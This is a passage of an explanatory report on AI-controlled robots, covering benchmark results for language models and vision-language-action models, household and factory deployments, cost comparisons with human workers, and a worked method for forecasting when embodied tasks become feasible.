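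Grasping was the main difficulty. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. This works for a box but is of little use with a pile of clothes. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, despite a warning that it was fragile.

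Astra scored 71.0 overall rather than 61 because failed episodes can earn partial credit. Its 39 failures averaged about 26 points out of 100, which added ten points to the overall score.

All ten scored episodes of a task also depend on the same practice session, so if a model happens to write down a poor method during practice, it can spoil all ten. Astra's 18-episode lead over Fable 5.2 is too large to be explained by chance variation between independent episodes, but only repeated practice sessions would show how much luck in practice matters.

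### Waiting and chained actions

The simulated robot spent only a small part of each session moving. An experiment by Robocurve on real arms suggests that better software can reduce such waiting. GPT-6 Astra or a later version of it had to stand three bottles upright, either with the original controls or with new tools that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. According to Laurente-Ticong, these were the results:

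| | Original controls | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The new tools were developed with OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. If they had made no difference to reliability, a gap of five or more successes would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so the savings in time and money are more striking than the gain in reliability.

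Long tasks remain difficult for models even with good tools. NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT test this with LADDER, a set of tasks that require progressively more actions. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, complete only about a third of the tasks that require eight to ten actions.

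If each action succeeds independently with the same probability, completing a third of such tasks implies a success rate of about 87% to 90% per action. Completing 90% of the ten-action tasks would take about 99%. A robot that succeeds nine times out of ten at moving one cup would therefore usually fail to clear a table that needs ten such moves.

### Comparing successive models

AA-Robotics-Sim is the only one of these tests with published scores for several models and their successors on the same tasks. All nine models can do the walking task perfectly, which adds ten points to every overall score, so the last column leaves that task out:

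| Earlier and later model | Overall score | Average on the other nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 29.1 to 57.5 | 21 to 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 46.1 to 71.0 | 40 to 68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | 33.1 to 53.7 | 26 to 49 |

In all three pairs, the newer model scored more than 20 points higher overall, a gain that sampling error alone can't plausibly explain. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than three months when GPT-6.2 Astra surpassed it. Differences between developers' models are less certain than those within a pair, because the models may have used different programming harnesses.

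CaP-X tests many models on the same tasks, but it was designed to compare levels of help. Any comparison over time has to keep results from its human-designed commands separate from results from its improved agent. Tsui and colleagues tested only Opus 4.5, so their study can't show a trend until someone runs a later model with the same exact positions, motion software and freedom to retry.

Even if a benchmark's tasks stay the same across model releases, the trend in scores applies only to that mix of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* makes this point about RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first. The model was poor at precise movements but very good at tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. A couple more precision tasks might have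 put another model ahead. The piano, chess and abacus tasks in AA-Robotics-Sim also give weight to working out an answer, which language models already do well.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers a longer period, but it compares the best available system at each date rather than one developer's models. Playground, which evaluates robot systems, has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of the benchmarks' tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026. By November, general language models held the top two places in Playground's overall ranking.

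## Robots trained on robot data: what they can do and how fast they improve

When a general language model controls a robot, it relies on skills it learned mostly from text, images and code. Robotics companies have instead mainly trained models on recordings of robots at work. These are often vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as MolmoAct in Anthropic's Embody tests. VLAs need data that chat models don't, so their progress won't necessarily follow that of chat models.

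### How a VLA learns to move

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from text and captioned images, and then train it on data from robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that a person operates a robot remotely to do the same task hundreds of times, and the model learns from the recordings. Each recording contains video from the robot's cameras and the movements the operator had the robot make.

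For every moment in a recording, the model receives the images and the instruction and predicts the operator's next movement. In the simplest version, training adjusts the model to reduce

error = average of (predicted movement − operator's movement)²

over all the recorded moments. Developers first do this with many tasks and often several kinds of robot, which gives the model general physical skills. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on recordings of the particular task they want done.

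Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) tested how much the first of these two rounds matters. The robotics start-up fine-tuned a version of its π0.6 model on household tasks such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, with less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. The model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. An ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned without the earlier robot training never succeeded and got only 9% of the way.

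So knowing what a key is and watching a few hours of demonstrations wasn't enough. Physical Intelligence sells the kind of model that won this comparison, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The result doesn't rule out a language model controlling a robot in some other way, such as by writing a program.

### How much new chat models help

Physical Intelligence argues that text from the web can't teach physical skill. Nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it and couldn't put it into words. On this view, a chat model that has become much better at mathematics may be no better at holding a sponge.

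Robot data is also slow to collect. Holson estimates that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data. If nine hours of recordings are enough for one task in one room, the next step would take 90 hours and the one after that 900, or more than five months of full-time work for one operator. A developer can speed this up by buying more robots and hiring more operators, but better chat models don't make collection faster.

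The opposing view is that language models now speed up robotics in several ways. They can plan the work for a VLA, as the Google model in Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* does. They can also supervise a VLA, though in Embody this helped only on tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. And they can help create training material. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, a general Google model, turned real camera recordings into thousands of simulated trials for a robot, and also helped researchers work out from video why a task had failed.

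Holson has partly changed position on how much language models help robots. A few years ago, language models could list the steps for making tea, but Holson considered that the easy part, since the robot still had to pick up the teapot. Holson now sees a large benefit in starting a vision-language-action model (VLA) from a model that already encodes what a teapot is and why someone might fill it.

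How much a better chat model helps a robot depends on why the robot fails. Suppose a robot chooses the right plan 90% of the time and carries out a correct plan 50% of the time, so that it finishes 45% of jobs. A perfect planner would raise the share of jobs finished to only 50%, while carrying out correct plans 90% of the time would raise it to 81%. Simulated practice is therefore the more important contribution if it improves movement. It is hard to tell how much it has helped, because Google's robot model also learned from 5,000 hours of touch data.

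### What robots could do in February 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed autonomous robots for Epoch AI. For each of 14 tasks, they took whichever robot did best and placed the task at one of five stages:

| Stage | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Inserting a key or another small object |
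| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the required skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and meet its safety and quality standards | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility |

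Robots are much better at warehouse picking than at furniture assembly, although both consist largely of grasping things and putting them somewhere. Amazon's Vulcan arm moves items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle one. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable. In the best furniture demonstration, a robot at UC Berkeley held planks in position while a person did all the screwing. The robot could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles.

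Package sorting is between the two. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, showed one sorting packages in an uncut, hour-long video. The robot was about 95% accurate but about four times slower than a typical worker. It also moved cardboard boxes quickly and plastic ones more gently.

How reliably robots fold laundry depends strongly on the range of items. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. DYNA's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers. These results are better evidence of reliability than any short demonstration, but napkins and towels are much more uniform than household laundry.

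Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle. They argue that a robot can work 20 hours a day, and that someone who is out for the afternoon hardly cares how long the folding takes. This argument is stronger for homes than for factories. A robot that takes 2.5 times as long as a person does as much in 20 hours as the person does in eight. One that takes ten times as long does only a quarter as much, so a company would need four robots to replace one worker on an eight-hour shift.

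### Why new objects and places are the main obstacle

Rivière and Denain identify transfer as the main bottleneck. Transfer is a robot's ability to cope with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. They recommend assuming that a robot lacks this ability unless someone has demonstrated it.

Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned the particular locks in its training recordings. Someone who wants a robot to open their front door would have to collect new recordings there. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe in an easy arrangement, and it succeeded 70% of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations of a messier arrangement, the success rate was only 40%.

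This is unsurprising, because a VLA learns the right movements for the positions that operators put the robot in during recording. If the sock is thicker or the table is lower, the gripper may end up in a position the recordings don't cover. The VLA's next prediction is then less reliable and can take the robot even further from familiar positions.

Transfer also varies with what is new. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the model's progress through tasks on a scale from 0 to 1:

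| What was new in the test | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 |
| Visual appearance | 0.81 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.76 |
| Task | 0.70 |
| Required movement | 0.54 |

The model's score barely fell when appearance changed, but it fell by about a third when the model needed new movements. This fits the idea that training on images and text helps a robot recognise things and understand requests, while new movements still depend on robot data. However, this is only one model, and the kinds of change may not have been equally large.

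The problem mostly doesn't arise in warehouses, because a company can arrange the shelves to suit the robot and keep them that way. A household can't reasonably retrain its robot whenever it buys new pans. Navigation is easier too, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

By February, robots could already transfer some skills to new homes. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model in about 104 homes, and the model then tidied unfamiliar bedrooms almost as well as one trained in those same rooms, though it often needed more than one try. Rivière and Denain point out that other changes may be harder to handle than a new room. A nearly full dishwasher needs different movements from an empty one, and dried food needs more scrubbing than fresh food.

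### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025, Holson posted 15 challenges for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. They cover doors, laundry, tools, fingertip skills and wet cleaning, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each category. Holson thought robots were good at folding towels because it needs no sense of touch, little finger control and a precision of only one to three centimetres. He meant the challenges to require more. To win, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a robot doing the task autonomously and taking at most ten times as long as Holson did.

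Holson expected robots to complete some of the bronze challenges within two months and the hardest challenges after 12 to 18 months. Physical Intelligence published its results in December, about three months after the challenges appeared. Among other tasks, its robots went through a self-closing door, turned a sock inside out, made a peanut butter sandwich and used a dog poop bag.

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 challenges. The company's own account seems to support ten, plus peeling an orange, which it doesn't count because its robot used a tool and the rules forbid tools. The robot also did an easier version of Holson's key task, picking the key up from a table instead of aligning a key dropped into its hand without putting it down. In a later post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson listed the harder version as unclaimed, along with peeling an orange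 by hand, hanging up a dress shirt and going through one type of door.

The contest rewards a robot's best run. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time needs about two attempts on average to produce a winning video, and one that succeeds 5% of the time needs about 20. The results therefore show that robots can perform these skills much sooner than Holson expected, but not that they can perform them reliably. Physical Intelligence says it did not do everything it could to make the robots reliable. The robots were also slow, taking about five times as long as a person to use a key.

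Holson concluded that the original expectations had "wildly underestimated" what a robot can do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter without force sensors, although the task had seemed to need a sense of force. A camera near the gripper shows the knife bending and the bread being squashed, and the model can learn from these images how hard the robot is pressing.

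Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. A robot has already done the tasks on video, but Holson expects making robots reliable and safe to take much longer, since a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. Self-driving cars took a similar path. Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

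Some of the remaining failures had more to do with the hand than the model. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. In April, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled one by hand. The robot was also 25% faster than Physical Intelligence's at unlocking and 30% faster at turning socks.

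Holson's second set of challenges includes throwing a yo-yo, catching an egg and putting on a duvet cover. Several of these require speed, which the first set hardly tested. A robot can make a sandwich even if it takes ten times as long as a person.

### Successive robot models on the same tasks

Holson's contest shows when a robot first managed a task, but not how much one model improved on its predecessor. NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard is better for measuring that improvement because it scores robot models on the same 120 simulated tasks. It includes three of Physical Intelligence's models: π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. The table also shows BiMind v0.5, the VLA with the highest score, and AMP1, an agent based on a language model.

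| Success rate | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 | BiMind v0.5 | AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 49.2% | 86.0% |
| Simple tasks | 7.2% | 20.2% | 29.7% | 51.6% | 86.8% |
| Complex tasks | 0.0% | 2.9% | 13.5% | 32.4% | 79.1% |
| Relations, such as counting and position | 6.4% | 23.3% | 33.8% | 58.6% | 86.2% |
| Visual properties, such as colour and size | 1.9% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 40.7% | 81.1% |
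| Procedures, such as stacking and turning objects | 0.5% | 6.4% | 21.8% | 43.6% | 89.3% |

Each VLA attempted every task ten times. The rise from 15.5% to 28.0% would be slightly too large to attribute to chance even if all ten attempts at a task always turned out the same, which would leave only 120 independent results.

Physical Intelligence's models improved in every category. From π0-FAST to π0.5, the log-odds of success rose by 0.5 on relations, 1.2 on visual properties and 1.4 on procedures. The weakest skills gained the most, so π0.5 is more balanced than π0-FAST. GPT-6.2 Astra's results with the humanoid were much more uneven.

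AMP1's lead is the strongest evidence here that progress in language models can carry over to robots. It beat the best VLA in every category, by the widest margin on complex tasks and procedures. AMP1 received depth information, which BiMind and the π models did not. Depth information can't fully explain the lead, though, because Cosmic also had it and succeeded in only 42.3% of its attempts.

Isola wrote in September that robots controlled by language models still performed far worse than dedicated systems. This is no longer true when they are compared with general VLAs in a simulator like RoboLab's, but it is probably still true when they are compared with a machine built for one job, such as a warehouse arm with more than 99% reliability. The leaderboard reports how fast each robot's hand moves but not how long the model takes to compute between movements, and that delay could matter a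 good deal on a real robot.

NVIDIA says models rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, a benchmark with real robots. Similar rankings don't mean similar success rates, so a model that succeeds 86% of the time in RoboLab's simulator might do much worse in a real kitchen. RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of models, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams did not complete all the comparisons assigned to them. NVIDIA has paused new submissions to RoboLab while it revises the process.

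### From demonstrations to factories

Since Epoch AI's assessment, more robots have been used outside the laboratory. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes two trials with partner companies in February. A laundry robot worked autonomously 92% of the time. At that rate, it would need help for almost 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour. In March, Physical Intelligence added a form of memory for tasks that take longer than ten minutes.

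In July, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which it says was its first model to control a humanoid's whole body, including walking, rather than only the upper body (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robots were still slow and clumsy at tasks requiring the most dexterity.

Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed about three and a half months later, in November. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), DeepMind tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks and reported that its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the older model's, depending on the task, and that it worked 20% to 30% faster. If these are relative increases, the older model succeeded at most half the time on any task where the rate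 doubled.

DeepMind also tried the new model on active production lines in two Mercedes-Benz factories, one in Hungary and one in Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time.

This is much better evidence than a laboratory video, but it covers one task, and DeepMind calls it a pilot. Apptronik's chief executive says the models improved a lot during a few weeks of additional training, so the 96% doesn't show how well the robot would do on its first day in an unfamiliar job. The task also resembles warehouse picking, which other robots already did commercially with over 99% reliability, so the humanoid's error rate was at least four times as high as theirs. The new result is that a general model in a general-purpose body came fairly close to their reliability.

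96% may not be enough for a factory. If the figure applies to each part and errors are independent, only 44% of 20-part trays would be completely right. At 99.9% per part, 98% would be. The robot can correct some of its own mistakes, but someone still has to find the rest.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult. DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks. DYNA's napkin robot is at the accuracy end of that trade-off, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 is nearer the other end. The Gemini model runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands, and only DeepMind's partners can use it.

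### What robots can do and what is worth paying for

Even a reliable robot may cost more than the person it would replace. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff for Anthropic, found that today's robots can do about three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of working time.

Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* reports that the study covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and that the researchers used Claude to help judge what robots can do. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) describes the study's scale, on which E0 means that no robot can do the task, E1 that a robot needs surroundings built for it, and E3 that it can work in unstructured places such as streets. E2 is between E1 and E3.

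Of the physical tasks, 26.3% were rated E0, 49.8% E1, and the remaining 24% or so E2 or E3. Two thirds of the tasks robots can do are therefore feasible only in purpose-built surroundings. This makes the headline figure easier to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that most handling tasks were still in the laboratory. Taxi drivers had the highest average rating, 2.2 out of 3, and most of the other highly rated jobs also involve operating vehicles.

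The method probably overstates what an employer could use today. According to *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026), the Anthropic researchers rated each task by whether robots demonstrated so far can do it. Holson's contest shows that a demonstration may be weak evidence of reliability. A language model also did some of the rating, and it may take a company's description of its own robot too literally.

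Sartor and colleagues instead measure how closely the abilities a job requires match the abilities that robotics aims to provide. They ignore whether current robots are good enough, what the robots cost and whether the law allows them. Hand sewing ranks near the top because it depends heavily on dexterity, even though dexterity is still one of robots' weak points. They describe their measure as an upper limit on where robots could affect work. It is useful for asking which jobs would change if transfer were solved, while the Anthropic study is closer to what is technically possible now.

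The Anthropic study then compares the yearly costs of a robot and a worker. Hand packing is one of the few jobs in which the robot is cheaper, at $45,400 against $49,000. For welding, cleaning and dishwashing, a robot costs 3.8 to almost six times as much as a worker. Cleaning robots are often slow and can do only some of the work, and a welding robot needs other equipment for all the tasks that surround the welding.

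People in the jobs most exposed to robots earn $22.88 an hour on average, compared with $52.97 in jobs that are not exposed. Robots are therefore most capable of the work where replacing a person saves an employer the least in wages.

If equipment costs keep falling by 3% a year, as they have in the past, the study estimates that it will take 40 years for robots to become competitive in just 10% of tasks. After 40 years, the cost would be 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of today's. More generally, if a robot costs R times as much as a person and its cost falls by a share d each year, the wait is

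years = log(R) / −log(1 − d)

If a robot costs five times as much as a person, it would take 53 years to match the person's cost if its cost fell 3% a year, but only 15 years if it fell 10% a year. This assumes that wages stay the same and that robots don't get better at the work.

The second assumption is doubtful. If a new model makes the same robot work 30% faster, each task costs 23% less, provided the owner has enough work to keep the robot busy. That saving equals almost nine years of prices falling 3% a year. DeepMind reported speed gains of 20% to 30% from a single release. More reliable robots would also save money, because one person could look after more of them. A software update can make a robot cheaper to use, so price and ability are hard to separate, although El Español's *Un robot ya puede hacer tu trabajo* (2026) argues that companies should now watch robots' prices rather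 than their abilities. The 40-year estimate is reasonable for hardware prices but probably too long for the cost of the work.

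## Forecasting when an embodied task becomes feasible

The 40-year estimate of when robots will be affordable extends one trend, the price of equipment. To forecast when a robot will be able to do a job at all, someone has to extend several trends, because one weak sub-task is enough to make the whole job fail. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Define the task, the setting and the reliability that the job requires.
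2. List the sub-tasks that the job can't do without.
3. Test successive models on each sub-task and fit a trend to the results.
4. Work out when each sub-task will reach the success rate it needs, and take the latest of those dates.
5. Allow for errors that build up from one sub-task to the next, for the lag from best runs to average runs, and for the move from simulation to a real robot.

### Defining the job

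Suppose a family wants to know when a general language model, controlling a wheeled robot with one arm, will be able to move their breakfast dishes from the table to the dishwasher. To make the question specific enough to forecast, we could require the model to put every dish in the rack, unbroken, within 30 minutes on nine mornings out of ten, without help and in a kitchen it has never seen. Each condition can change the answer by years. For example, getting the robot to work in only one kitchen is far easier, because a company can train it on recordings from that kitchen.

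Badly defined questions also produce forecasts that are hard to grade. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s...* (2025), objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to human-level AI, so anyone who expected much less had no suitable answer. LEAP also asked what percentage of its panelists would eventually pick each scenario as the best match, rather than how likely each scenario was.

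### Multiplying the sub-tasks

Clearing the table might involve five sub-tasks: finding the dishes, driving to the table, picking the dishes up, placing them in the rack, and checking that nothing is left. If these fail independently of one another, the chance of completing the job is the product of their success rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If five sub-tasks each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed together only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the whole job to succeed 90% of the time, each sub-task needs a success rate of 97.9% (0.9^(1/5)), and for the job to succeed 99% of the time, each needs 99.8%. If one sub-task is picking up ten dishes, each pickup has to succeed 99.8% of the time for that sub-task to reach 97.9%.

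Without the assumption of independence, five sub-tasks at 90% could give anything from 50% to 90%. The result is 50% if no two of them ever fail on the same morning, because the five failure rates of 10% then add up. It is 90% if they always fail together, for example because the kitchen is too dark for the camera one morning in ten. These invented cases show how far the answer can move:

| How five sub-tasks combine, if each succeeds 90% of the time when tested alone | Whole job |
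|---|---|
| One sub-task does worse because an earlier one gave it poor information | 43% |
| No two ever fail on the same morning | 50% |
| They fail independently | 59% |
| On 5% of mornings they all fail, and otherwise they fail independently | 72% |
| They fail independently, but the robot can redo most failures once | 87% |
| They always fail together | 90% |

The 43% comes from error propagation. A test of one sub-task usually supplies correct inputs. Drone-Bench presumably did so in the navigation test that Claude Fable 5 passed before flying a real drone into a wall. Suppose the robot picks up dishes 90% of the time when it knows exactly where they are, but 40% of the time when its estimate of their position is off by a few centimetres. If half of its estimates are off by that much, it succeeds 65% of the time in the real job. With the other four sub-tasks at 90% each, the overall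 success rate is 0.9⁴ × 0.65, or 43%. So each p in the formula should be the success rate with the inputs that the earlier sub-tasks actually produce.

Recovery works in the other direction. If r is the share of failures that the robot notices and can still put right, and it gets one more try at those, the success rate of a sub-task becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p)·r·p

With p at 90% and r at 80%, p′ is 97.2%, and five such sub-tasks succeed together 87% of the time. This is a large improvement, and it doesn't require the robot to get better at any single movement. But r is close to zero once a plate has hit the floor, and every retry uses up some of the 30 minutes.

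METR cites an observation by the philosopher Toby Ord that if longer tasks have more steps and every step must succeed, success should fall exponentially with task length instead of following METR's logistic curve. For a model with a 50% time horizon of one hour, the exponential curve gives a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds, while the logistic curve with the usual slope gives about 18 seconds. The choice of curve can therefore change the estimate about threefold at the reliability a household would want.

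### A worked extrapolation

The figures in this example are also invented. Suppose the best model a year ago picked up all the dishes in 20% of attempts, and the best model today does so in 47%. On the log-odds scale, where L = log(p/(1−p)), that is a rise from −1.39 to −0.12. The gain is 1.27 in 12 months, or 0.106 a month. If the trend is a straight line on this scale, the wait for any target is

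months = (L_target − L_now) / monthly gain

A success rate of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so the model's log-odds must rise by another 2.32, which takes about 22 months at the forecast rate of progress. It would take 15 months if progress were 50% faster and 44 months if it were half as fast.

Sampling error alone can produce a range that wide. If each of the two success rates comes from 100 trials, the 95% interval for the gain is 1.27 plus or minus 0.63, or about half the gain in each direction. The uncertainty in today's 47% widens the range somewhat. With 20 trials per model, which is common in tests on real robots, the interval for the gain includes zero. The forecaster can't rule out that there has been no progress, so the data put no upper limit on the date.

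The choice of scale matters most for high reliability. A straight line through the percentages rises by 27 points a year, reaches 90% after 19 months, and passes 100% before the end of the second year, which is impossible. A straight line through the log-odds gives a date for 90% that differs by only three months. The gap is larger at 97.9%, the success rate each sub-task needs for the whole job to work nine times in ten. The percentage line reaches that rate after 23 months and the log-odds line after 38.

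If all five sub-tasks followed this same invented trend and failed independently, the whole job would develop like this:

| Months from now | Each sub-task | Whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 2% |
| 12 | 76% | 25% |
| 22 | 90% | 59% |
| 38 | 98% | 90% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 99% |

Someone who tested only the whole job today would see about one success in 44 attempts and might conclude that the task was decades away. In this example, going from success on 90% of mornings to 99% takes almost two more years, so the definition should include the required reliability.

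Real sub-tasks progress at different speeds, so the forecaster calculates a date for each and takes the latest. METR similarly expects the date at which AI can take over a kind of work to depend on whichever skills models learn last. But the latest of several best guesses is usually too early. If each of the five sub-tasks independently has an even chance of being ready by a given date, the chance that all five are ready is 0.5⁵, or 3%. For the whole job to have an even chance, each sub-task needs an 87% chance. The latest date needs much less correction if one sub-task is far behind the rest, or if the same improvements in the model advance all five.

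### From a test to a kitchen

The last step is to adjust for the differences between the test and the job, because a trend in test scores describes only the test. On Drone-Bench, average runs trailed the best runs by about six months, so a forecaster whose trend uses best runs should add a similar delay. The success rates in the dishes example are already averages over all attempts, so adding six months there would count the same gap twice.

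To extend a forecast from simulation to the real world, the forecaster needs at least one model's results in both. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator but only 75% in real kitchens. The gap is 1.10 in log-odds, which takes about ten months to close at 0.106 a month. This raises the estimate for the dishes from 38 months to 48. If progress could be up to 50% faster or 50% slower, the range is 32 to 96 months.

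This assumes that the gap between benchmarks and real tasks stays constant. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because a task that is easy to run and score is also easy to train on, but it doesn't know whether performance on real tasks lags by a fixed amount or improves more slowly. A fixed lag adds the same ten months to the forecast for any target. If progress in real kitchens is half as fast as in the simulator, reaching any target takes twice as long, and the forecaster needs a separate trend for real robots.

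If a simulator pauses while the model thinks, speed needs to be listed as a separate sub-task, because a real robot's surroundings don't pause. Even with speed included, the forecast only estimates when the robot will be able to do the job, not whether it will cost less than a person.

### Scores that are a fraction of a baseline

In July 2026, the best model reached about 47% of baseline at reconstructing an office for Drone-Bench. A fraction of baseline isn't a success rate, so using this number in the formula in place of the invented 47% would give a meaningless result. A model that beats the baseline by 20%, for example, scores 120%, for which the log-odds don't exist. A score of 100% would need infinite log-odds, although it only means that the model has matched the people at Andon Labs.

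The forecaster can use one of these instead:

- the share of runs in which the model's program matches or beats the baseline, which is a proper success rate;
- the error in physical units, such as how far the map misplaces a doorway, extended to the point at which the drone fits through;
- the relation between map scores and successful flights, if someone has flown the drone with maps of different quality.

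At the rate in the dishes example, a success rate of 47% would take 22 months to reach 90%, but GPT-6 Astra reportedly passed the whole benchmark about two months after the July results. The rate was invented, so this isn't a failed forecast, but it shows how little one could tell about the time remaining from the 47% success rate.

### Where the assumptions fail

The procedure assumes that the list of sub-tasks is complete, that progress is steady, that no other route avoids the slowest sub-task, and that nobody trains for the test. Failures of these assumptions bias the date in different directions:

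| What happens | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| The list omits a sub-task | Too early |
| Progress slows down, for example for lack of data | Too early |
| Developers train for the test without improving the skill | Too early |
| The real job supplies worse inputs than the tests | Too early |
| A new technique speeds up the slowest sub-task | Too late |
| Another route avoids the slowest sub-task | Too late |
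| Developers concentrate on the slowest sub-task because it is the obstacle | Too late |
| The robot can notice and undo its mistakes | Too late |

An omitted sub-task is especially harmful because it has no trend, so it can't affect the latest date. The small models that flew a simulated drone to its target but didn't stop at the right time would have looked nearly ready if the list had included only flying. A forecaster can test a list by having people write the best program they can for each item and running the programs together. If the robot still fails, something is missing. Drone-Bench's five sub-tasks passed this test, which supports Anthropic's description of them as probably sufficient for the job. No similar test can show that all five are necessary, because someone may find a way to do the job without one of them.

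When there are several routes, the forecast becomes the earliest date among them, with each route held back by its own slowest sub-task:

date = min over routes (max over the sub-tasks in that route)

Robots have often done tasks by methods that people hadn't considered. Physical Intelligence's robot spread peanut butter by watching the knife bend, although the task had seemed to need a sense of force, and GPT-6.2 Astra's humanoid carried boxes between its palms without grasping them. If a forecaster gives each of two independent methods a 30% chance of working by a given date, the chance that at least one works is 51%. Forecasts that consider only one method will therefore tend to be too late. However, many proposed methods face the same obstacle, so considering more of them changes the forecast little.

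The assumption of steady progress is the easiest to check. A forecaster can leave out the newest model's result, fit the trend to the older ones, and see how far the prediction misses. METR found no domain in which progress was slower than exponential, but it suspects a selection effect, because researchers may build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. A field that is about to stall would then rarely appear in the data. One reason to expect a slowdown is the shortage of robot data, which the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes as a significant bottleneck. The slowdown may affect only vision-language-action models, because a general model that writes its own control programs depends much less on such data.

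Training aimed at a test can make the forecast date too early or too late. If a developer drills the model on one simulator's plates and cups, its scores rise faster than its skill, and the forecast is too early. But developers can also use a published list of sub-tasks to decide what to work on. If they collect better data for the slowest-improving sub-task, the improvement is real, and a forecast based on the old trend is too late. Testing the model in a new kitchen with unfamiliar dishes will usually distinguish real improvement from the effects of drilling.

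### The record of benchmark forecasts

The best evidence on how far such trends miss comes from software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Four of the five benchmarks reported ordinary percentages, so their results fit the log-odds formula. The last column divides the gain that models actually made in log-odds by the gain that the median forecast implied:

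| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score | Actual gain relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
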